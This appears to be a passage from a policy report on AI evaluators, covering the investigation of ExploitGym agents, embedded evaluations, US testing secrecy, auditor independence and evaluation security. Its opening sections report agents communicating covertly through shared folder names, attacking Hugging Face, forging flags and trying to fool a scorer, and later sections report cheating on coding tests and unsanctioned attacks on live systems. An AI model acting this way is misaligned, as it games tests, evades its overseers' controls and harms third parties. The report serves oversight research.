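The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested this last approach. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined the attack.

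OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This method was bound to overrepresent the attackers. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

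The investigators tested OpenAI's claim that the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the week of the attack.

Their main finding was that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of a shared software store. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had got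 the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Investigators could have confirmed the break-in from ordinary network logs, but they could hardly have worked out this chain of reasoning from them. That took people who understood both AI agents and the benchmark, and who could read the agents' own words.

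The investigation also had serious gaps. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI had deactivated it, so nobody could check how it would behave in a similar situation. The agreed scope ended on 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The investigators could not run every model involved or search the training data for similar incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need both abilities.

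They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. METR admits this was a weakness. One of its analysis agents missed a large amount of data, another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist, and METR couldn't rule out that some had lied. In six days, the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Reading the records of a large incident can cost far more than running a test, and this sum equals 4% of CAISI's basic annual budget.

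The account of what the agents did is mostly convincing, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The selected anecdotes about the agents' reasoning deserve more caution. The investigators could not determine whether it could happen again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Anthropic had already committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

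Anthropic has gone further towards keeping that promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers (separate from AL1 to AL3), with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators work on narrowly defined questions.

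OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
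- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. Since outsiders had not done this on closed models by January, it could be a real advance, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

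Critics soon objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Those two can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

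The critics are right about the pledge. Outsiders learn which questions to ask by talking to staff, and an evaluator who can't do so freely depends on the developer's idea of what is relevant. But the programme covers training records and unfinished models, which METR did not have when it tested Sol in June. It therefore addresses the weakness Apollo identified, at least for the parts of development OpenAI has selected.

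It is too early to judge the results. Apollo's pilot runs into 2027, and METR has not yet published its first risk assessment from inside Anthropic under the new terms. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The reports should show whether evaluators had enough access and resources, but it will be harder for outsiders to tell whether the findings influenced decisions.

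### Who should develop which tests

In a memo for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, Thurnherr and colleagues consider four ways to develop an evaluation. A government institute can do it alone or with contractors, a government or company can fund an outside group to work independently, or the AI developer can do it. They propose nine criteria for choosing between these options. They would first identify which bodies are capable of developing a particular test, then decide which of them is most suitable.

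Four of the criteria concern the risk. The first is whether a body has the necessary expertise, or could build it in time. The second is how much secret information the work requires, which favours governments for some weapons tests. The third is urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the memo favours whichever body can produce one fastest. The fourth is incentives. Developers want good results for their models, and outside evaluators may want to please the companies that hire them, so public bodies should do more where preventing the harm is especially important.

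The other criteria concern the method. Some tests work on any model, and an organization can develop them without special access. Others must be adjusted to a particular model through repeated trials, so whoever builds them needs about as much access as whoever runs them. Cost also matters, because specialist knowledge and data can be expensive.

These criteria often conflict. The organization that could develop a biological test fastest may lack clearance to see the relevant intelligence, and the one with the best incentives may have nobody who can write the software. This is an argument for joint development, which the memo says combines specialist skills with access to classified information but requires more coordination. The criteria concern who should develop tests, but they also help in deciding who should receive results, because a recipient needs much of the same knowledge to interpret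 a result.

### Cyber, biology and loss of control

The clearest comparison is in cybersecurity, where UK AISI and Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges and Sol solved 15%. On UK AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every run that finished and Sol succeeded in none. Both evaluators found Astra much better, but someone who saw only Irregular's results would conclude that it still fails at most hacking tasks, while someone who saw only UK AISI's would conclude that it always succeeds.

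Both sets of results can be correct, because separate challenges measure the range of a model's skills, while an attack on a network needs only one route that works. Irregular's results are therefore a useful second opinion on the government's, and the difference is a good reason to give defenders both. UK AISI still has the advantage overall because it had time to spend on a realistic network and help from the NCSC. CAISI's recent public record is too thin to compare.

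The two groups are harder to compare in biology, because evaluators have good reasons not to publish details. Classified knowledge gives governments an advantage on some questions, but Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overestimating how often testers need a security clearance. For example, a specialist without one can test how well a model helps with laboratory methods and troubleshooting. An organisation such as SecureBio could therefore do much of the basic testing, and cleared officials could then judge what the results mean for particular threats. At Anthropic, though, SecureBio's current task is to check the company's reasoning in the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report, which is a narrower job than running independent tests on the model.

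The case for independent evaluators is strongest in testing for loss of control. Apollo Research and UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same severe time limit, so being a government body brought no visible advantage. The two groups tested Sol with different methods and found related problems. METR caught the model cheating on coding tasks, and UK AISI saw it occasionally attack a simulated supplier without permission. UK AISI's result is easier to interpret because it designed its test to measure behaviour, whereas METR designed its test to measure ability and the cheating spoiled it.

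But METR and Apollo have since gained access to training records and to staff inside the companies, and METR has investigated a major incident on site. They can learn things from this work that even a very good test before release wouldn't reveal. Secret intelligence about attackers gives the government a great advantage in biology, but it is much less useful here because the danger comes from the developer's model running on the developer's own systems.

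## To whom do recipients answer for how they use results?

A recipient that understands a result can still misuse it or keep quiet about it. An official might use a finding to punish an unpopular company, and an evaluator might soften one to please a client. Accountability makes this riskier for the recipient. It requires that recipients have a duty to explain what they did with a result, that someone can demand the explanation, and that misuse or silence has consequences.

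In principle, governments should be accountable for how they use results, because legislators can question officials and control their budgets, and courts can order agencies to hand over documents under freedom-of-information laws. Americans tried all of these methods in 2026 but had few answers by the end of the year.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Commerce Department's May 2026 announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions about it.

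A June Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, gives a likely explanation. Its unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they finished an executive order on AI security. After the president signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect.

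CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, so its findings could still reach some officials. But as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Publishing its findings had been one of the few ways CAISI could make them hard to ignore.

The motive for the halt is unclear. It may have been entirely national security, but some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was cooperating closely, but she did not address the motive.

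The timing also needs explaining, because a pause to put the order into effect should end when that work is done. The administration finalised the order's testing framework in August, but Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, was still not publishing. Other parts of the order may have taken longer. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

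A government institute's practice of publishing lasts only as long as the government in power allows it. UK AISI still publishes regularly, but so did CAISI until officials told it to stop.

### The unreleased framework and the lawsuit

The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to some models. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework should set out the government's duties on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure while it has a model, and cover the "trusted partners" that get a model before the public does. It therefore contains much of what outsiders would need to judge whether the government is meeting its obligations.

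The administration showed the framework to a small group of companies, which accepted it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that there were no plans to publish it and that much of the industry did not know which models it covered. CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) describes the first attempt to obtain the framework through the courts. In August the nonprofit requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government programme that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. Three weeks later, no agency had produced any records. Cairncross's office had replied only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

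That excuse had some basis. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 information requests for the quarter that ended in June 2026. But the office processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13.

Protect Democracy sued the cyber director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

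Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal in detail. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. They were:

- The framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that included national security and the confidentiality of internal advice.
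- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority. It claimed that this too was confidential advice.
- 28 messages to AI developers, totalling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners. The government said it had drawn the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

US law makes it difficult for an agency to justify withholding a whole document. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the usual rule that an agency must release any part of a record that isn't exempt, unless that part can't be separated from the exempt parts, and that a court can order it to do so.

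The government's case seems strongest for the customer lists and weakest for the framework. According to Axios, the executive order classifies the testing process and the threshold for covering a model, but not the framework. The framework's seven pages of rules, which several companies have read, probably contain something fit for the public. Still, a government can lawfully show secrets to a company without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by 6 November.

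Even if Protect Democracy won completely, its lawsuit would not reveal any evaluation results, because its requests cover only the rules, the participants and the legal basis. The lawsuit is also slow. The nonprofit argued in September that companies were already releasing models under the framework, and that a later judgment would come too late for the public to examine the rules. Events since then have supported that part of its argument.

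### What Congress can demand

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it limits access to advanced models, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. The senators were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer. AP reports that Congress also began asking that month why CAISI had stopped publishing.

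That will soon change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control the committees and their subpoena powers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of investigations into subjects ranging from AI companies to data centres and Elon Musk. CAISSI's unpublished reports will compete with all of these for attention.

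Congress could also require publication. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the bill that would write CAISI into law, FedScoop reported, so members of both parties support giving the centre a firmer basis. If publication were a legal duty, the government would have to explain any halt.

However, an agency can breach such a duty. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law publish its annual reports online, but in 2026 it took down the whole public collection, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see the reports. The law still gave the two members of Congress who complained a clear breach to cite, which CAISI's critics lack.

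### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The White House argues that some aspects of testing must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold the tests, which can reveal what the government knows about weapons and attackers. It may also justify withholding the threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. A list of trusted partners might help thieves choose targets.

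The Pentagon also argued that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine its reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses, so reports that are harmless individually might be dangerous together. This is a serious argument, but without limits it would justify hiding almost anything. A White House spokesperson went further, telling reporters that the government had no obligation to broadcast information just because it was unclassified. That statement is about the government's discretion and doesn't identify any harm from publication.

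Critics mostly accept that some details should stay secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* agrees that evaluations should not reveal anything useful for an attack, but calls for specific restrictions instead of secrecy about the whole process. It warns that people will suspect favouritism when the government approves a model, and political punishment when it blocks one. Publishing the evaluation criteria, as it proposes, goes too far if they include a threshold that a developer could game. But the government could surely publish who decides, how a company can object, and what officials may do with a result.

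The objection has support across the political spectrum. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the campaign with the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists both the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute among the signatories.

Critics quoted by AP also fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. AP gives no example, and CAISI's testers may be working as honestly as before. But the centre publishes no findings, so outsiders could hardly detect an altered one. Officials who dislike a developer could also exaggerate a bad result, and that concern is harder to dismiss now that the White House has removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher.

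The executive branch can keep information from the public and still share it with some people outside the branch. The senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex is a sensible model, because members of Congress could use the annex to check whether the public answer is fair. Their staff would need security clearances and enough expertise to notice what was missing.

### Whom independent evaluators answer to

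US freedom-of-information law applies to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand files from METR or Apollo Research. Independent evaluators answer to their funders, to the developers they sign contracts with, and to readers, who will stop trusting them if their work is poor. Evaluators have a real incentive to keep that trust, because they have little to offer without a good reputation, but readers can only judge the reports they see.

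*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which examined practice up to December 2025, found that developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, even from regulators. Developers can strongly influence what an evaluator examines, when it does so and what it publishes. Some developers' safety reports don't name the evaluators, so readers can't ask them whether the report describes their work accurately.

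Non-disclosure terms are reasonable when they stop an evaluator from publishing a model's design or a way around its safeguards. But a clause that covers particular kinds of information is very different from one that lets the developer approve the evaluator's conclusions, and readers can't tell which kind an evaluator has signed if the contract is secret. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, which helps, though the excerpts may leave out the most important terms.

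A developer can also limit bad news without censoring anything, by narrowing the scope of the work. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded whether OpenAI's response was adequate, and the investigators rightly said so publicly. If an evaluator couldn't disclose such a limit, readers would assume it had looked and found nothing wrong.

Payment from developers creates a conflict of interest for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Among AI evaluators, METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, while Anthropic will pay Faculty directly.

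Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator also needs access to the model. AP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator financed entirely by donations could still lose its most important work after a harsh report. Government evaluators face the same pressure where access is voluntary, as UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 shows. There is no public evidence that either kind of evaluator has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

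### Rules for keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues propose a system in which private auditors examine developers under public supervision. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the existing contracts well and could also benefit from more demand for audits. Still, many of the proposed rules would restrict auditors.

The paper would forbid lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. Audit firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting, and their pay could not depend on the result. The paper recognises that the rule on pay is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for the next contract. It calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies, with progress by the end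 of 2026. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty suggests that auditors still depend directly on the companies for their pay.

An audit firm should also avoid depending on any single client for much of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. But a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%, and there may not be enough developers for that. The paper accepts that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that firms may need other kinds of clients.

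People often move between developers and evaluators, so the paper recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period before someone audits a former employer. The field has few experts, and a long waiting period could exclude too many of them. A recent employee could therefore do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also draws on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, the limits on its access and any restrictions on publication. An evaluator could disclose all of this without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

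Of the proposed rules, those on publication are the most relevant to whether a company could hide a bad finding. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to black out. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

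The statement of fairness is a good idea because it takes little effort and needs no new law, but it helps only if the developer publishes a summary. Before the audit starts, while neither side knows the result, the developer should therefore commit to publishing one.

Finally, the paper proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw an auditor's credentials. To keep any one government or the industry from controlling it, several governments would appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing. The body would create consequences for auditors that are mostly missing today, but it would require legislation, probably in more than one country. Until then, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

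### How a bad finding could disappear

A government can bury a finding by classifying it, telling its testers not to publish it, or ignoring it. An independent evaluator can also bury one, usually leaving less evidence, by accepting a narrow scope, delaying a report until the model is in use, or staying silent to protect its next contract.

In the lawsuit against the White House, the government refused to release any pages, but it still had to list what it was withholding. Outsiders therefore know that the framework exists in writing, how long it is, and that officials sent developers 28 messages about trusted partners. If a developer and an evaluator quietly agreed to drop a finding, nobody would have to produce such a list.

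So far, the public has learned more about CAISI from government insiders than from any formal procedure. Unnamed sources disclosed the June instruction to the Journal, and two former officials told AP about the White House's request for informal reports. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

US law generally protects federal employees who disclose a serious danger to public safety, but not if they make classified information public. To stay protected, an employee who wants to warn about a classified finding must therefore go to an inspector general or another authorised recipient. That route is useful only if the recipient can act and is independent of the people who classified the finding.

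For the private sector, Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels through which developers' employees can report concerns, and rewards for doing so. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Both protections should cover an evaluator's staff. A tester whose employer has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement may be the only outsider who knows about a problem, and should be able to tell a regulator without fear of a lawsuit. Otherwise, the problem may come to light only if another evaluator finds it or the model causes harm.

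### Does it help to send a finding to both?

Sending a finding to both a government and an independent evaluator makes it harder to suppress, provided the same pressure can't silence both. Suppose each has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a bad finding. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both keep quiet is 9%. But if both would give in to the same threat, such as the developer withdrawing access, the chance could be close to 30%.

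Their incentives do differ in other ways. A White House that wants to protect an American company has no direct authority over a nonprofit's publications, and a nonprofit's donors can't give orders to a government institute. A second government helps for the same reason. For example, UK AISI published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 a month after CAISI had to stop publishing. This is only weak evidence, because the White House had little reason to hide a result that favoured American models.

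Each recipient should know that the other has the finding, and their contracts should let them discuss it. An official is less likely to suppress a result if an evaluator could ask about it in public. The evaluator is also somewhat protected, since the developer can't be sure which recipient raised the alarm.

Each recipient may assume the other is dealing with the problem. The developer can prevent this by stating, when it sends the finding, which recipient is responsible for acting on it and by when.

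## How well can recipients protect results and models?

Sharing a finding with a second recipient makes it harder to suppress, but also gives thieves another target. Results can leak, including, in the worst case, a working attack. Someone can steal the model, or a login to it, through the evaluator's staff or computers. A test can also reach systems outside the test environment and harm people who never agreed to take part.

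These failures need different protections. Background checks on staff make a deliberate leak less likely, for example, but they don't stop an AI agent from escaping a poorly isolated test environment.

### The RUSI study of independent evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of letting outsiders test closed models. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study in May 2026. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 people took part, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project financially. The study argues against blanket restrictions on outside access, although a developer might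 want that access portrayed as dangerous.

It covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it can't show that government bodies are any safer. It also concentrates on what people do, deliberately or by accident, and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the model.

The study lists seven security risks:

- Model theft, in which an adversary gets a working copy of the model. The adversary may steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or train an imitation on its answers, which is known as distillation.
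- Capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, in which an adversary changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. The change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.
- Jailbreaks and other safety bypasses, which get around the safeguards but leave the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure, in which someone reveals sensitive material through a mistake or poor protection.
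- Credential compromise, in which an adversary gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

An eighth category, weaponisation, is the use of the model to cause real harm, which could follow from any of the others.

Most of the study's examples come from elsewhere in the technology industry, and none involves an evaluator leaking a test result. In the closest example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Approving the recipients did little to protect the model because each of them could copy it.

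### One row of the Access–Risk Matrix

The study's Access–Risk Matrix rates eight kinds of access against these risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Medium means that the access helps an attacker significantly, and low means that it helps only a little or indirectly. For evaluation data and results, the ratings are:

| Risk | Rating | Reason |
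|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not applicable | |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Results show what the model can do and how its development is going |
| Model manipulation | Low | Same as above |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
| Weaponisation | Low | Threat models could help attackers choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods could get out |
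| Credential compromise | Medium | Attackers could obtain logins to the testing systems |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | |

In the study's matrix, accidental exposure is the only risk rated high for results, so carelessness is the main concern. Overall, results and ordinary question-and-answer access are the least risky kinds of access, and permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest.

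This row shows why Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, since it covers everything from a one-line verdict to the details of a working attack. The low rating for weaponisation seems right for a score, but much too low for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or for code that exploits a flaw in common software. The reason given for model manipulation is also unconvincing, since knowing what a model can do doesn't obviously help anyone tamper with it. The matrix is more useful as a checklist of what could go wrong than as a measure of how likely each problem is.

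### Old logins and other weaknesses

Stolen logins and access that continues after it is needed make the other risks worse, whatever kind of access the evaluator has. Suppose an evaluator finishes a test in March and nobody closes its account. Anyone who finds the password in October can use the model, and the evaluator is unlikely to notice because it no longer uses the account.

The study has little evidence of how often people keep access after a project ends. Its example is a folder of guidance for Anthropic's data workers that a contractor had left open to anyone, which is closer to accidental exposure. But the safeguards take little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway. Developers can make logins expire automatically, check regularly who still has access, and close accounts as part of a checklist at the end of each project.

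The other remedies are also mostly standard practice in cybersecurity. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. Data minimisation means evaluators request only what they need for the test. Evaluators would also pass a security assessment before getting access, log in with hardware keys, destroy data afterwards, and notify the developer of any breach. If they discovered a dangerous capability, they would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

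The study assigns every technical control to the developer, and most other controls to the developer and evaluator jointly. That works for logins, which the developer issues, but less well for transcripts on an evaluator's own laptops, so the security assessment should cover how the evaluator stores them. The study also lists no control for model manipulation, even though permission to change the model is the riskiest access in the matrix. The nearest remedy is to do any extra training in an isolated environment, which the study lists as a protection against jailbreaks.

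Some of these protections make testing harder. A developer that reviews an evaluator's sessions might catch someone copying the model, but it would also learn the evaluator's methods, which is why UK AISI asks developers not to log its tests. Data minimisation depends on evaluators knowing in advance what they need. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators didn't know, and had to return for more records after seeing the gaps in the first set.

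The access evaluators need is also growing. At a May 2026 event described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants said testing through an ordinary online connection was no longer enough for the most advanced models. A rule that limits evaluators to the minimum access they need must therefore allow that minimum to rise.

### Theft through a contractor

In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyber attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its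 report.

SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic said the breach had stayed within an outside vendor's environment and affected none of its own systems. That is only partly reassuring, because unauthorised people were still using the model. The case illustrates how an intruder can combine a contractor's access with an old leak from another company. It isn't evidence that evaluators are careless, because neither outlet describes the vendor as an evaluator.

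Governments face the same risk when they use contractors. The EU AI Office pays contractors for much of its technical help, and SpecterOps helped UK AISI build Zero Energy. A developer that trusts a government evaluator should therefore ask which of the evaluator's contractors can see the model or the results.

### Tests that reached live systems

In 2026, tests run by developers, Irregular and UK AISI all reached other people's live systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to real organisations. They happened in a misconfigured environment provided by Irregular, and OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for the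 test in which they acted against real people. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, but the testing had begun three days earlier. The NCSC warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work around 1 October, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These incidents don't favour either governments or independent evaluators, but they suggest that a developer should ask any evaluator how it isolates its tests and who monitors them while they run.

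### What governments can add

Governments have three protections that most independent evaluators lack. The first is the security clearance. Before letting someone see secrets, a government investigates matters such as their criminal record, debts and foreign contacts. This should exclude some people whom a foreign government could bribe or blackmail. The government can later withdraw the clearance, and even people who have one are supposed to see only the secrets their job requires.

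Governments also have classified facilities, where staff normally leave their phones outside and use computers with no connection to the public internet. Someone abroad who steals a password can't simply log in to these computers, and staff can't easily email a transcript to the wrong person. An AI agent that broke out of a test there would also find it much harder to reach outside systems. But a model that can't look things up online or download tools may perform worse than it would for a real attacker, so the test could underestimate the danger.

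The last protection is criminal law. In the United States, unlawful disclosure of national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison. A federal employee who improperly reveals a company's trade secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, even if the information isn't classified. Stealing trade secrets is a crime for anyone, including an independent evaluator's staff, and US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with it. Governments therefore have a clear legal advantage over independent evaluators in protecting weapons information, but a smaller one in protecting commercial secrets.

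CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The extra protection could matter a lot when a model's safeguards are off. A classified environment also lets a weapons scientist ask secret questions without showing them to the developer. NIST did not say how many tests had taken place there.

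Governments also have protected channels for sharing secrets with one another. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, announced in October 2026, provides for sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

Classification makes a result harder to use as well as harder to steal. Most software maintainers and hospital managers have no clearance, so an official must write an unclassified version of a warning before they can act on it, and may be too cautious about what to include. Classification also makes outside scrutiny harder. A government can also clear a private evaluator's employees and let them work in a classified facility, which would give an independent specialist much of the protection that government staff have.

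### When governments fail to protect secrets

Governments have lost sensitive material despite these protections. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the US Commerce Department, which now houses the US testing centre. They got in through Microsoft's cloud service, so the supplier was partly at fault.

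The most relevant case for evaluation results is the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published many of them in 2016 and 2017. Attackers built one into WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An evaluation that produces a working attack creates a similar secret, and a leak could do comparable damage.

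Clearances and the threat of prison don't stop every insider from leaking either. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, but the documents remained public.

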